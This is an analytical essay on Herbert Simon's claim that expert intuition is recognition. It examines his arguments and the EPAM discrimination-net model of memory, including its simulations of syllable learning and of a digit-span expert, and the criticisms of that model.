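# Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition, and its limits

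## What did Simon mean by calling intuition recognition?

Herbert Simon (1916–2001) was an American social scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who helped found artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology and won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978. For much of his career he argued that expert intuition is a form of recognition. For example, a chess master may glance at a position and think of a good move, or a doctor may look at a patient and think of a disease. According to Simon, the expert notices something familiar and this brings back knowledge from memory that contains the answer, so expert intuition requires no special faculty.

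"Intuition" here means a quick answer or judgement that a person reaches without being able to report how. It need not be correct, and it differs from insight, which is the sudden discovery of a solution after a period of failure. "Recognition" means identifying something as familiar, which gives access to the information stored in memory about it. Simon claimed that recognition is the mechanism behind expert intuition, and sometimes made the stronger claim that it is the only mechanism.

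### The cook in Singapore

Simon stated the view most bluntly in 1992, in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, the text of a keynote address to the American Psychological Society. He imagines three women talking in Tamil on a street in Singapore. One of them, whom her friends regard as an expert cook, is describing a new recipe. When a friend asks how long the dish should stay in the oven, she answers, then adds that she has no systematic rules for such things. She says she just uses her intuition, and that it is all a matter of experience.

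According to Simon, the cook has just stated the theory of expert performance that psychologists had reached through research and modelling. A feature of the situation acts as a cue, triggering the retrieval of information from her memory that gives her the cooking time. He concludes, "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition."

An everyday comparison supports this. People recognise a friend without knowing which features made the recognition possible, and they cannot describe those features well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out. They are aware that they have recognised someone, and they can now draw on what they know about that person, but they are not aware of the process itself. So the cook's inability to say how she knows is no sign of an unusual power, because people have the same inability when they recognise a friend, which nobody finds mysterious.

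The comparison makes intuition less mysterious, but it explains less well how the answer is reached. When we meet a friend, the things that come to mind (a name, a job, the last conversation) are already in memory in that form. The cook's recipe, however, is new to her. If someone told her the cooking time along with the recipe, she is remembering it, and there is little intuition to explain. If she is judging the time from her experience of other dishes, Simon does not say how she gets from those dishes to this one. The cook is also an invented example, which can illustrate the theory but is not evidence for it.

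### Chunks, productions and search

The theory behind the example distinguishes short-term memory, the few items a person can hold in mind at once, from long-term memory, the large, lasting store of what the person has learned. A chunk is a group of elements that experience has made into one familiar unit, such as a word, which a practised reader takes in whole rather than letter by letter.

Simon gives a formula from which one can work out how much a chunk is worth. The psychologist Alan Baddeley had shown that short-term memory keeps its contents for only about two seconds unless the person rehearses them, aloud or silently. Other experiments had found that it takes about 300 milliseconds to fetch a familiar chunk from long-term memory and about 80 milliseconds to pronounce each syllable. The longest string a person can retain is then the longest one that fits into two seconds of rehearsal:

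2,000 = 300C + 80S

Here C is the number of chunks in the string and S is the number of syllables. If every chunk is a one-syllable word, each takes 380 milliseconds and the person can hold about five. If every chunk is a familiar four-syllable idiom, each takes 620 milliseconds and the person can hold only about three, but those three contain twelve syllables. Someone who did not know the idioms, and had to treat each syllable as a separate item, could hold only about five syllables.

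Gobet and Chassy explain in *Expertise and Intuition* that Simon assumed experts and novices share the same mental limits. Both attend to one thing at a time and hold only a few items in short-term memory. They also use much the same methods for solving problems. Experts differ because, through practice, they have learned to recognize a large number of patterns and to link each one to something worth doing.

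Simon modelled that link as a production, a rule of the form "if this pattern is present, take that action." *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996) gives the example of an open file in chess, a column with no pawns on it. An experienced player who sees one immediately thinks of moving a rook there. Simon notes that this may or may not be the best move, but it is one to consider. Recognition has therefore supplied a candidate that the player still has to evaluate, so calling it "the answer" is not quite accurate.

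A production resembles the stimulus-response link of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained conduct by learned reactions to the environment, and Simon readily acknowledges that it descends from that idea. But the behaviourists' stimulus was always outside the person, whereas the condition of a production can be something held in memory. It can include a goal, so the same sight can prompt different actions in people who want different things. One production can also trigger another. When a doctor notices symptoms, they bring to mind a diagnosis or a further test, and the diagnosis then acts as the condition for retrieving a prognosis and a course of treatment. Simon calls the whole arrangement an "indexed encyclopedia", in which the conditions are the index and the knowledge they lead to makes up the articles. EPAM, the program he wrote with Edward Feigenbaum, was meant to explain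 how experience could build such an index.

The alternative to looking something up is to work it out. Before he gets to the recipe, Simon teases his audience by saying that the women are discussing the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs. A person who meets the puzzle for the first time has no stored solution and has to use heuristic search, which means exploring possible steps towards the goal and using rules of thumb to limit how many to try. In Simon's psychology, most thinking consists of search and recognition.

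Intuition and analysis also work together, and Simon was firm that there is "no incompatibility" between them. A chess master in a tournament spends much of the time looking ahead at how the game might continue. When playing several weaker opponents at once, the same master hardly looks ahead and picks moves by recognising the weaknesses those opponents have created. Simon judges this rapid play to be weaker than tournament play, "but only a little weaker". A cook can look through her refrigerator and quickly put together a tasty meal, though she can usually make a better one with time to plan. In both examples, recognition accounts for most of the skill, and analysis improves the result slightly. This is an empirical claim, and even if it is true of chess and cooking, it might not be true of, say, structural engineering.

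### The argument in premises

Simon never set his case out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Expert intuition is fast, and the expert cannot report its derivation.
2. Recognition is also fast, and people cannot report how they do it.
3. Experience stores a great many patterns in memory, together with knowledge of what to do when they appear.
4. A program that has only such patterns and such knowledge can perform as the expert does.
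5. So recognition is sufficient to explain expert intuition.

The first three premises are fairly safe. Even Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who argued with Simon for years over whether artificial intelligence was possible, accepted most of their content. Gobet and Chassy point out that both men thought intuition is fast, requires long practice, and depends centrally on perception. They disagreed about what kind of process that perception is.

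The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Simon's evidence for it is the success of computer programs, including expert systems such as MYCIN and INTERNIST, which imitated medical diagnosis. He writes that at the core of such a system is a set of productions that can recognise cues, and that the system is "hence, capable of acting intuitively". But he says in the same passage that expert systems may also have some capacity for reasoning and heuristic search. When a program with both abilities reaches a good diagnosis, its success does not show how well it would have done by recognition alone. Running the program again without the search would test this. Simon recommends such experiments, in which the researcher alters one component of a program and observes the effect on its performance, but he does not report one for intuition.

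If such a program performs well, recognition is enough to do the task, but people may still do it another way, as Simon knew. Some programs solve the Tower of Hanoi by planning in an internal model of the puzzle, while others choose each move from the current position of the discs, and he says that only extensive empirical study can establish when people use which strategy. His preferred method is to compare the program's steps with a person's, using think-aloud reports or recorded eye movements. The more observations the program fits, relative to the number of productions in it, the more credible it is as an account of human thinking.

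This method is weakest for intuition. By Simon's own figures, a person thinking aloud produces at most one clause or phrase every two or three seconds, and recognition takes much less time than that. More importantly, people by definition cannot report how they reached an intuition, so there are no reported steps to compare. Evidence that people use recognition has to come indirectly, from the errors they make, the time they take, and what they can remember after a brief look. EPAM and the studies of chess masters matter to Simon's case because they provide such evidence.

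### What "nothing more" adds

The argument above ends in a claim of sufficiency. Simon's slogan goes further. To get from "recognition can explain expert intuition" to "intuition is nothing more than recognition" he needs another premise:

6. No other process produces quick answers whose derivation the person cannot report.

The 1992 article contains no argument for this. The likeness between the cook and the person who meets a friend doesn't establish it, because two different processes can both be quick and hidden from the person. For example, a native speaker of Tamil, the women's language, can tell at once that a sentence she has never heard before is ungrammatical, and she usually cannot say what rule it breaks. Her judgement has both marks of intuition. Yet when Simon discusses how to explain the women's grammar, a few pages before he comes to the cook, he proposes a program that parses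 sentences, or works out their structure, rather than suggesting that the speaker has the sentence stored in memory.

Simon could reply that a parser can itself consist of productions. Each step recognises a small familiar pattern and acts on it, and a rapid chain of such steps ends in the judgement. But Simon notes that quite general programming languages, such as OPS5, consist entirely of productions. If every process that productions can carry out counts as recognition, then so do working through a proof and heuristic search, and the statement that intuition is nothing more than recognition no longer rules anything out. The statement has content only if recognition means something narrower, namely that the person identifies a familiar pattern and retrieves what is associated with it in memory. In that narrower sense, premise 6 is a substantial claim that could easily be false. The Dutch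 psychologist Adriaan de Groot, whose objection Gobet and Chassy report, thought it was false. In his view, intuition also combines elements into solutions that the person has not met before.

The other half of the slogan, "nothing less", is also imprecise. Greeting a friend by name involves recognition, but nobody would call it an intuition. For recognition to count as intuition in the ordinary sense, it has to retrieve an answer to a question that the person, or someone else, might have expected to have to think about. Simon could accept this minor correction without giving anything up, but he would have to give up more to correct premise 6. It seems best to treat the sufficiency claim as Simon's theory and "nothing more" as a conjecture that he stated as if it were a result.

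### Analysis turned into habit

Five years earlier, in *Making Management Decisions* (1987), an article for managers, Simon had called intuition and good judgement analyses "frozen into habit and into the capacity for rapid response through recognition". He was arguing against the popular idea that managers are either analytic or intuitive, perhaps depending on which half of the brain dominates. First5000's *Intuitive management or logical management?* (2011), a management blog's paraphrase of Simon, summarises his argument as follows. Physiological research does not support the romantic version of the divided brain. A chess grandmaster usually thinks of a good move within seconds, then spends up to half an hour checking it for a hidden weakness. A manager needs both analysis and intuition.

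Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar who studied how managers spend their days, did not accept Simon's treatment of intuition. He corresponded with Simon about it and traces the start of his doubts to his book review, *Review of the "New Science of Management Decision"* (Mintzberg, 1977).

The 1987 formula, "frozen analysis", and the 1992 formula, "nothing more than recognition", are compatible, and both attribute the quick response to recognition. But the 1987 formula also includes the claim that the person once worked out the stored answer. Gobet and Chassy describe Simon's theory in this way too, with the expert first reaching a solution by slow problem solving and later retrieving it from memory. The 1992 formula does not specify where the answer came from. The cook may have analysed how heat affects her ingredients when she was learning, or she may have copied her mother or learned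 by trial and error. Any of these would leave her with a cue and a cooking time attached to it, but only the first is analysis in any ordinary sense.

Conversely, analysis can become habitual without turning into a stored answer. Most adults have "seven times eight is fifty-six" in memory and retrieve it. A person who has practised adding two-digit numbers until it takes a second has probably not stored every sum. She still carries out the procedure, only faster and with less attention. Both skills are analysis turned into habit, but the quick addition is not recognition in the narrow sense that makes the 1992 slogan informative. So the 1987 thesis makes a claim about learning that the later one does not need, and only the words "through recognition" keep the 1987 thesis from also covering reasoning that has merely become faster.

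An expert whose intuition is frozen analysis can in principle go back over the reasoning and see whether it still applies. But if the expert learned the link between cue and response by imitation, or by trial and error, there may be no reasoning to check.

### Barnard and the non-logical mind

Simon's interest in intuition predates his work with computers and goes back to Chester Barnard, a telephone company president who wrote about management. In a 1936 lecture called "Mind in Everyday Affairs", printed in 1938 as an appendix to his book *The Functions of the Executive*, Barnard divided mental processes into logical and non-logical ones. Logical processes are conscious reasoning that can be put into words or other symbols. Non-logical processes cannot be expressed this way and are known only through the judgement, decision or action they produce. Barnard thought that executives depend heavily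 on non-logical processes. His definition of them is close to Simon's later definition of intuition.

In the fourth edition of *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, Simon (1997) acknowledges a "special debt" to Barnard for *The Functions of the Executive*, for an extremely careful review of the preliminary version of his own book, and for a foreword. The two men also exchanged letters, which Wolf (1995) published with the lecture in *Decision processes as analysed by Chester I. Barnard*.

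The original text of *Administrative Behavior* already contains something like a production. Simon uses "choice" for any process that selects one action from the many possible, whether or not the person deliberates. His example is a typist who strikes a particular key because practice has established a reflex between a letter on the page and a finger movement. Simon calls this action rational in some sense because it serves a goal, even though it involves no conscious thought. His later theory of intuition changes little beyond replacing the letter with a richer pattern and the finger movement with stored knowledge.

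However, Novicevic, Hench and Wren (2002), in *"Playing by ear" . . . "in an incessant din of reasons"*, hold that Simon and Barnard differed about intuition. They also credit Barnard with anticipating, by nearly two decades, almost everything the philosopher Michael Polanyi would say about tacit knowledge, the knowledge that people have but cannot put into words. This suggests one difference between Simon and Barnard. Barnard classed processes as non-logical because they resist being put into words. Simon thought the inability to express them was a limit of the person rather than of the process. The cook cannot say how she knows the cooking time, but a psychologist could explain it by writing down the productions that generate her answers. If that is right, intuition is non-logical only from the cook's point of view.

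### The limit that Simon stated

If stored experience explains intuition, then intuition should fail where people lack relevant experience. Simon drew this conclusion himself in *On How to Decide What to Do* (1978). He wanted to interest economists in how people make decisions as well as in which decisions they make, especially under uncertainty. He wrote that accumulated experience may let people behave in nearly optimal ways where it is relevant, but that it will be "of little help when genuinely novel situations are presented".

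In a passage quoted by the website Farnam Street, Simon says that their store of recognisable cues lets experts respond to "new situations very rapidly". This is consistent with intuition failing in genuinely novel situations, because a situation can be new as a whole but have familiar parts. Almost every middle-game position in chess is new in this way, and so are the contents of the cook's refrigerator on a given evening. Simon gives a precise example in ZBIE, a language-learning program. After learning from sentences paired with diagrams, ZBIE can write a correct sentence about a scene it has never processed before, provided that the scene consists of familiar kinds of objects in familiar relations. In a genuinely novel situation, this condition would not hold, so no stored pattern would match, nothing would come to mind, and the person would have to fall back on search.

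An expert who recognizes nothing has to fall back on search, which is slow, but she knows that something is missing. Simon's 1978 sentence fits a cook who is handed an ingredient she has never seen better than one who bakes a familiar dish in an oven that runs hotter than her old one. The second cook sees every cue she relies on, and the usual cooking time comes to mind as quickly as ever. Her experience is no longer pertinent, but she can't tell that from recognition alone.

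## How does EPAM learn to recognise things, and does it err as people do?

Simon compared expert memory to an indexed encyclopedia, but the comparison doesn't explain how the index forms. EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer) is a computer program that starts with almost no index and builds one by learning from its mistakes. According to History of Information's *Edward Feigenbaum Programs One of the First Computer Models*, Edward Feigenbaum developed it for his 1960 doctoral thesis under Simon's supervision. Simon was still publishing new versions in 1995.

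EPAM first simulated a person memorising nonsense syllables, such as DAX and JIR, in a laboratory. Psychologists liked these syllables because they mean very little, so people learn most of what there is to know about them during the experiment. People also make many mistakes with them, in patterns that a theory of memory should reproduce.

### The experiment

In the paired-associate version, a device called a memory drum shows the first syllable of a pair, such as DAX, in a small window, and the person tries to say the second, JIR, before the drum turns and reveals it. The person goes through the list repeatedly, with the pairs in a new order each time, until they reach some standard, such as one trial without an error. In the serial version, the syllables form a single list in a fixed order, and each one is the prompt for the next.

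People sometimes give the response that belongs to a similar syllable, or get a pair right, then wrong, then right again. Learning new pairs also makes them worse at old ones. In *EPAM*, a short course handout, Rapaport (2002) distinguishes a program that gives all the correct answers, which is easy for a computer; one that matches only a person's correct answers; and one that also matches the person's incorrect answers, including the forgetting. He puts EPAM in the last group. Any lookup table can pair DAX with JIR for ever, so most of the evidence for EPAM as a theory of human memory comes from the way it errs.

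### Growing a net

EPAM receives each syllable as a code, not as printed letters. The code is a string of binary digits that records the features of each letter, such as whether its shape is closed. Katzer's (1970) doctoral thesis, *A Theoretical Model of Human Language Processing*, which describes the early versions in detail, gives ten digits per letter, five of them redundant.

The code passes through a discrimination net, a branching series of tests. Each test checks a feature of one letter and sends the code down one of two branches, to another test or to an endpoint. An endpoint may hold an image, which is a full or partial copy of a syllable the program has already learned. The program recognises the syllable if the code matches the image, and otherwise it has something to learn.

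Feigenbaum's example, which Katzer reproduces, starts with the pair DAX–JIR. The two syllables differ in their first letter, so the program builds a test on some feature that separates D from J, such as a closed loop, which D has and J lacks. DAX then goes to an endpoint on one branch and JIR to an endpoint on the other. The program stores JIR in full because it must produce it as a response, but it needs only enough of DAX to recognise it.

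The next pair is PIB–JUK. P has a closed loop, so PIB follows the same branch as DAX to the same endpoint. Storing PIB there would destroy the image of DAX, so the program compares the two syllables, finds a difference between P and D, and inserts a new test at that endpoint. The test could check whether the loop reaches the bottom of the letter, as it does in D but not in P.

JUK has no loop in its first letter and therefore arrives at JIR. Both first letters are J, so the program looks for a difference elsewhere. It scans the letters in an order called the noticing order, which is initially first, third, second, because people usually attend to the ends of a syllable before the middle. R has a loop and K does not, so the program adds a test for a loop in the third letter. Because the third letter was useful, the program moves it up one place in the noticing order and will now check it first.

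With these illustrative features, the net grows as follows:

| Just learned | If the first letter has a loop | If the first letter has no loop |
|---|---|---|
| DAX–JIR | DAX | JIR |
| PIB | Does the loop reach the bottom? Yes: DAX. No: PIB. | JIR |
| JUK | Does the loop reach the bottom? Yes: DAX. No: PIB. | Does the third letter have a loop? Yes: JIR. No: JUK. |

The net now separates four syllables with three tests, none of which checks the middle letter. It contains only the tests the program has needed so far to tell syllables apart.

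The program connects each stimulus with its response by storing a response cue with the image of the stimulus. The cue is a partial description of the response, just large enough to find it in the net at the time the cue is stored. When the program learned DAX–JIR, the letter J was enough because JIR was the only syllable on its side of the first test. To answer DAX, the program sorts DAX to its endpoint, finds the cue J there, and sorts J through the same net to reach the full image of JIR, which it gives as its response.

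PIB–JUK needs a longer cue. The noticing order now starts with the third letter, so the program tries K alone. That fails because the test at the top of the net is on the first letter. The program then adds J, and the cue "J, blank, K" reaches JUK. In a 1963 review, excerpted in Chessprogramming wiki's *EPAM*, Feigenbaum and Simon divide the program's processes into two for performance, recognising and responding, and two for learning, adding tests and storing cues.

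### Forgetting without losing anything

Suppose DAX comes up again. EPAM recognises it and finds the cue J, as before. It sorts J down the no-loop branch to the new test on the third letter, but the cue has no third letter, so EPAM picks a branch at random. It reaches the correct response, JIR, half the time and the wrong one, JUK, the other half.

Several familiar facts about human learning follow from this. The program can get the same pair right on one trial and wrong on the next with no change in what it has stored, which psychologists call oscillation. Learning JUK has damaged the recall of JIR, which is retroactive inhibition, the interference of later learning with earlier. The program has also forgotten JIR, in the sense that it cannot reliably produce it, even though the image of JIR is intact at its endpoint and the cue J is unchanged. The net around them has changed, so the cue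 that was once enough to find JIR is now ambiguous. People often fail to recall a name but recognise it at once when someone says it, and EPAM gives a simple mechanism for this.

The program repairs a cue only after a failure. When it answers JUK and the drum then shows JIR, it lengthens the cue to "J, blank, R", which works until another similar syllable arrives. If it answers correctly by luck, it leaves the weak cue in place. The chance of three lucky answers in a row is one in eight, so the fault will usually show up soon, though it may have been there for some time before then.

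Katzer follows the program through a serial list of six syllables: KAG, LUK, RIL, PEM, ROM, TIL. Early on, the cue stored with KAG is the single letter L, which is enough to find LUK. On the third trial the program learns TIL, which reaches the same endpoint as LUK, and it adds several third-letter tests there. On the fifth trial KAG still produces LUK, but only by chance. On the sixth it produces nothing, and the program then extends the cue to "L, blank, K". This version can add up to three tests at once, which leaves some endpoints empty. When a cue leads to an empty endpoint, the program gives no answer instead of a wrong one.

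The same run contains a different kind of error. On the fourth trial the program answers PEM with TIL, which is the correct response to ROM. PEM and ROM still pass the same tests at that point, so PEM reaches the endpoint for ROM and the program uses the cue stored there. This is stimulus generalisation, in which a person gives one stimulus the response that belongs to a similar one. PEM and ROM share only one letter, and a reader would not find them especially alike. EPAM treats two things as alike if its net does not yet separate them, so similarity depends on which confusions have already occurred.

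A syllable from outside the list can have the same effect. In the small net above, DUP would pass both of the tests that lead to DAX. If the stored image of DAX is only a D, DUP matches it, and the program responds with JIR. A net can therefore produce an immediate answer to an item it has not learned. This is useful if the new item resembles the old one in the respects that matter. Otherwise the answer is wrong but comes out just as fast, and nothing in the retrieval marks it as a mistake.

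Katzer counts random processes as a weakness in models of this kind when they stand in for a decision that the researcher cannot yet explain, so the random choice at an unanswered test deserves some suspicion. The structure of the net implies that recall of JIR will become unreliable once JUK is added, but the prediction that it will fail exactly half the time rests on the random choice alone. Forgetting without loss is a property of EPAM II, the version in these examples. In its successor, EPAM III, a new response can overwrite an old one and destroy the link.

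### Why recognition can be fast

Simon's account requires recognition to be quick even when a person knows an enormous number of patterns, and a net can do this with few tests. In a balanced two-way net, each additional layer of tests doubles the number of endpoints, so fifteen layers give 32,768 and sixteen give 65,536. One estimate is that a chess master knows 50,000 patterns, and a net with that many endpoints needs about sixteen tests to reach any of them.

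Richman, Staszewski and Simon (1995), in *Simulation of Expert Memory Using EPAM IV*, assume that each test takes about 10 milliseconds, so sixteen tests take 160 milliseconds. At the same pace, comparing an object with 50,000 stored patterns one by one could take more than eight minutes. Richman and his colleagues contrast recognition with association, the more deliberate movement from one item in memory to a linked one, and allow about 250 milliseconds for each step of association.

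The net may not be balanced, because EPAM adds tests wherever a confusion occurs. In the worst case, a net with two branches at each test could become one long chain, with endpoints along its length. EPAM III reduces this problem by allowing many branches at a single test. For example, it can branch on which letter comes first instead of checking the letter's features one at a time. With ten branches at each test, five layers are enough for 100,000 endpoints.

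Richman and colleagues also hold that people are aware of what they recognise but not of the steps that led to it. Simon wanted this feature for his account of intuition, and the speed of the process makes it plausible. But it is an assumption about people that the program does not demonstrate. A programmer could have EPAM print every test it made, so a theory of why people cannot report their own steps would have to add something about awareness.

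### Errors in the middle of a list

When people learn a serial list, they make the most errors on items in the middle, fewer on those at the end, and the fewest on those at the beginning. In *A Theory of the Serial Position Effect*, Feigenbaum and Simon (1961) derived this curve from both a program and a simple mathematical model. They assume that a learner takes a fixed average time, *k* seconds, to learn each item and can hold very little in immediate memory meanwhile. The learner therefore has to take the items in some order, and organises the work around anchor points, the items that stand out. In an ordinary list these are the two ends.

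Katzer describes the procedure for EPAM I, the simplest version. The program chooses at random between the first and last items and memorises its choice. The neighbour of that item then becomes the new end of the list, and the program chooses again. For a list of six, this implies that the program on average learns the items in positions one to six at turns 2.0, 3.7, 4.8, 4.8, 3.7 and 2.0. A learner keeps getting an item wrong until its turn comes, so errors are most common in the middle. Each position's share of all errors does not depend on *k*, so the shape of the curve does not result from choosing a convenient speed of learning.

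If the learner chooses each end of the list equally often, however, the error curve is symmetrical, whereas people make fewer errors on the first items than on the last. To reproduce this difference, the theory needs the modest extra assumption that the learner favours the start of the list. The idea of anchor points also predicts that if the experimenter makes a middle item stand out, for example by printing it in red, it should become an anchor point too, and people should make fewer errors near it. Katzer reports that altering items in the middle does change the curve, and that the simulated data agree closely with the human data.

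This is a real success, but it is not much evidence for discrimination nets. The curve comes from the order in which the learner takes the items, and it would look the same if the learner stored them in a list or any other structure, provided that storing each item took about *k* seconds.

### Similar syllables and familiar ones

EPAM's explanation of the effects of similarity and familiarity depends more on the net itself. When the syllables in a list are similar, the net sorts more of them to the same endpoints, so the program needs more tests to separate the stimuli and longer cues to find the responses. Each extra test takes time to learn, and until the program has learned it, it gives wrong answers of the kind already described. EPAM therefore predicts that lists of similar syllables will be harder to learn and that a second list will interfere more with the first if the two are alike.

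In 1964 Simon and Feigenbaum used EPAM III to extend the theory to familiarity and meaningfulness. Its net has separate regions for letters, syllables and pairs, and once the program knows a syllable, it can use it as a single component of a pair. A learner who already knows CAT and DOG only has to learn that they go together, whereas unfamiliar syllables have to be learned before they can be paired. Building a new chunk takes about eight seconds in the later EPAM IV, so learning the syllables can easily take up most of the time spent on a list. Studying them beforehand should therefore help.

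Richman and colleagues count the effects of similarity and familiarisation among EPAM's successes, and cite Feigenbaum and Simon's 1984 survey of them. They add the effect of presentation speed. Bugelski found in 1962 that the total time people need to memorise a list of pairs does not depend on how fast the experimenter shows them. If the pairs are shown twice as quickly, people need about twice as many trials. EPAM IV reproduces this result because it learns one step at a time and each step takes a certain number of seconds, so the total time stays roughly the same however the experimenter divides it into trials.

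These results are better evidence than the serial position curve because one small set of mechanisms produces several different effects, without a separate rule for each. But they cover a narrow range of tasks. Katzer lists three things that neither EPAM II nor EPAM III explains: proactive inhibition, in which earlier learning makes later material harder to remember; free recall, in which people report a list in any order; and backward association, in which a person who has learned to answer DAX with JIR sees JIR and thinks of DAX. EPAM II has trouble with backward association because it stores a cue to JIR at the endpoint for DAX but stores nothing about DAX at the endpoint for JIR.

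### The man who remembered 104 digits

The most detailed comparison between EPAM and a person came much later. James Staszewski had studied a man known as DD, who trained almost daily for more than three years to memorise long lists of digits. An experimenter read him random digits at one per second, and he had to repeat them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he succeeded and one digit shorter if he failed. DD began with an ordinary span of seven to nine digits and reached 104 after about 865 sessions.

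DD was an experienced runner, and he broke the digits into groups of three or four that he could interpret as running times or, failing that, as ages or dates. The digits 4, 2, 4 became a mile in four minutes twenty-four seconds. He also noticed patterns such as the symmetry of 1331. To keep the groups in order, he used what Richman and colleagues call a retrieval structure, a memorised hierarchy of empty slots that he prepared before each list and filled as he listened. Orators since antiquity have used a similar method, imagining the items of a speech in the rooms of a familiar building.

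A net of chunks could not have done this alone, because building a new chunk takes about eight seconds in EPAM, and DD had to deal with a new group of digits every three or four seconds. Filling an existing slot takes only about 300 milliseconds. Richman and colleagues therefore gave EPAM IV a retrieval structure modelled on the one DD had described, along with his categories and the kinds of pattern he noticed. They also gave it a way to search memory by association when it has only part of a group, such as "4, 5, blank". The program can try each digit from 0 to 9 in the gap and check whether this leads to something it has recently used.

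They ran the program twice through all 865 sessions, with different random digits. Each time it started with a net of 109 nodes, added about one chunk per list, and ended with about 3,400 chunks. Since its strategy stayed the same, all its improvement came from the growing stock of familiar digit groups. For the first 500 sessions its span and DD's rose together, and the two curves crossed repeatedly. DD then stayed at about 80 digits for some 250 sessions before climbing to 104. In one run the program kept climbing to about 100 and then fell back. In the other it stayed between 80 and 90 for a long time and finally reached about 110.

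EPAM, like DD, made more errors on groups of four digits than on groups of three. On thirty lists of more than a hundred digits, it got 3.0 per cent of the four-digit groups wrong and 1.5 per cent of the three-digit groups. There are ten thousand possible groups of four digits but only a thousand of three, so the program had already encountered a smaller fraction of the longer ones. The same explanation may well hold for DD, although a group of four also has one more digit to forget.

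At the end of each session DD could also recall most of the digits from all its lists, grouped by category rather than in the order he had heard them. This suggests that he had stored them twice, once in the slots and once among his running times and ages. Richman and colleagues show why he needed more than one record. To recall a whole list of thirty groups half the time, DD has to recall each group with a probability of about 0.977, because 0.977 to the power of thirty is about one half. The program loses a quarter of what it puts in the slots, so with no other record it would almost never recall the whole list. But if it has three independent records of a group, each with the same chance of being lost, and any one of them is enough, the chance of losing all three is 0.25³, or about 1.6 per cent. The probability of recalling each group is then about 0.984, slightly higher than DD needed.

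The main weakness is the forgetting rate of 25 per cent, which Richman and colleagues chose because it gave the best fit. At 20 per cent the program passes a hundred digits more quickly, and at 30 per cent it may never reach a hundred. They defend the choice with a separate estimate from DD's data, which put his rate of forgetting patterns at 23.6 per cent. This strongly supports their choice, although it covers only one of the kinds of information that the program forgets.

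The fit may also make EPAM look better than it is for other reasons. DD probably began with several hundred running times in his head, perhaps 500 or more, which should have given him a faster start than EPAM, which had none. But he was still working out his strategy, while EPAM had its strategy from the beginning, and that should have slowed his start. Richman and colleagues point out both differences and suggest that they balance. They may, but a close fit is weaker evidence for the model if it depends on two errors cancelling. Richman and colleagues also decline to treat the strategies as adjustable parts of the theory, arguing that they came from watching and listening to DD and not from fitting his scores. This seems fair, but it means that the simulation takes his strategy as given and explains only what he could achieve with it.

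### Where the nets fall short

EPAM can learn which features to test from a set chosen by people, but it cannot invent new ones. In the early versions, people supplied the letter codes by hand because nobody had written the routines to turn a syllable into its code. In EPAM IV, Richman and colleagues built by hand the part of the net that decides whether a group of digits is a mile time or an age. This limit hardly matters for nonsense syllables, since literate adults can already tell a D from a J. It matters more for Simon's account of expertise, because a doctor who sees something in a patient's face that a student misses may have learned to pick out a feature that the student does not yet perceive as one.

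The early versions also had trouble with repeated items. If a list contained the same syllable twice, both occurrences had the same code and went to the same endpoint, which held only one cue, so the program could not learn that KAG led to LUK the first time and to TIL the second. People find such lists difficult but can learn them. EPAM III attaches other properties to a syllable, such as its colour or its position at the start of the list, so that the net can test for those too.

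Douglas Hintzman built several versions of a rival program, SAL. Like EPAM, it learns by growing a net, but it can keep more than one response at a single endpoint. According to Richman and colleagues, this let SAL simulate experiments in which one stimulus has several correct responses, as well as how response times change as people learn a list. EPAM IV eventually adopted SAL's multiple responses. Feigenbaum wrote an archive note on the manuscript of Hintzman's *Explorations with a Discrimination Net Model for Paired Associate Learning* (1968), guessing that the work might have begun as a paper for a graduate seminar that Feigenbaum himself had taught.

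Lawrence Barsalou and Gordon Bower made a more hostile criticism in *Discrimination Nets as Psychological Models* (1984). They argue that nets of this kind are psychologically implausible because each test depends on the outcome of the one before, a property they call test contingency. This makes a net extremely sensitive to a missing or incorrect feature. In the small net above, if a smudge hides the loop of the D in DAX, the first test sends the syllable down the wrong branch, to the syllables that begin with J. A person who knew the list could probably guess the syllable from the A and the X, which are still clear, but those letters don't help the net on that branch. Barsalou and Bower also object that a net identifies things partly by features they lack, as this one finds JIR partly by the absence of a loop in the J, and that it takes in only one feature at a time. They compare nets with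 models that have less test contingency or none, such as Pandemonium, an early scheme for recognising patterns.

This is a serious problem for Simon's larger claim, because experts often have to recognise a situation from incomplete or misleading features. It is also a reason to doubt that a net would detect an analogy between two situations that look quite different. EPAM IV's search by association is a partial remedy. When a feature is missing, the program can try the possibilities to fill the blank, but a wrong feature leaves no blank to trigger the search.

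### What a successful simulation proves

Richman and colleagues ask whether EPAM's mechanisms are "sufficient to account for the observed phenomena". They do not claim to have refuted the alternatives, and they put off comparing EPAM with other models until somebody has extended those models to expert memory. They even say that EPAM's net does essentially the same job as the hidden layers of a neural network, which lie between its input and its output.

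A working program is useful because it shows that a few simple operations on lists of features are sufficient to produce oscillation, interference and the bowed curve, which a person might reasonably have doubted. Writing it also forces the theorist to specify steps that a verbal theory can leave out. But people may still produce these effects through different steps, as Simon accepted.

Simon himself supplied a good illustration in a 1967 paper with Gregg, described by Katzer, on how people learn a simple concept from examples. Bower and Trabasso already had a mathematical model of this, in which a learner either knows the concept or does not, and moves from ignorance to knowledge with a fixed probability after each error. Gregg and Simon wrote a family of programs that differ in how the learner chooses the next hypothesis, for instance in whether the learner avoids hypotheses that the current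 example has just ruled out, and showed that the same mathematical model follows from every program. They took this as a point in favour of programs, which specify the process in more detail than equations do. But it also means that a count of errors that fits the equations fits all the programs equally well, so we cannot use the count to determine which program is true of people.

It is unclear which parts of a program belong to the theory. Hintzman published his program's code in *Learning and Memory in a Discrimination Net*, and Feigenbaum remarked in a note on the manuscript that this followed the prevailing view of the time that the program is the theory. Katzer cites Frijda's more careful view that the program only represents the theory, because it always contains processes the researcher does not believe in. EPAM's coin toss looks like one of these processes. If so, the theory is that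 an incomplete cue makes people's recall unreliable, and the fifty per cent chance is an incidental detail of the program.

EPAM can be tested more strictly than by a single good fit. Richman and colleagues ran EPAM IV again on the older syllable experiments and kept most of its numerical settings the same across tasks, which limited how freely they could adjust the program to suit each result. One could also test a prediction that EPAM's rivals do not share, such as the one that follows from test contingency. If people use a net, hiding a feature that they test early should impair recognition far more than hiding one that they test late, however informative the two features are. Barsalou and Bower argue, in effect, that people do not behave this way.

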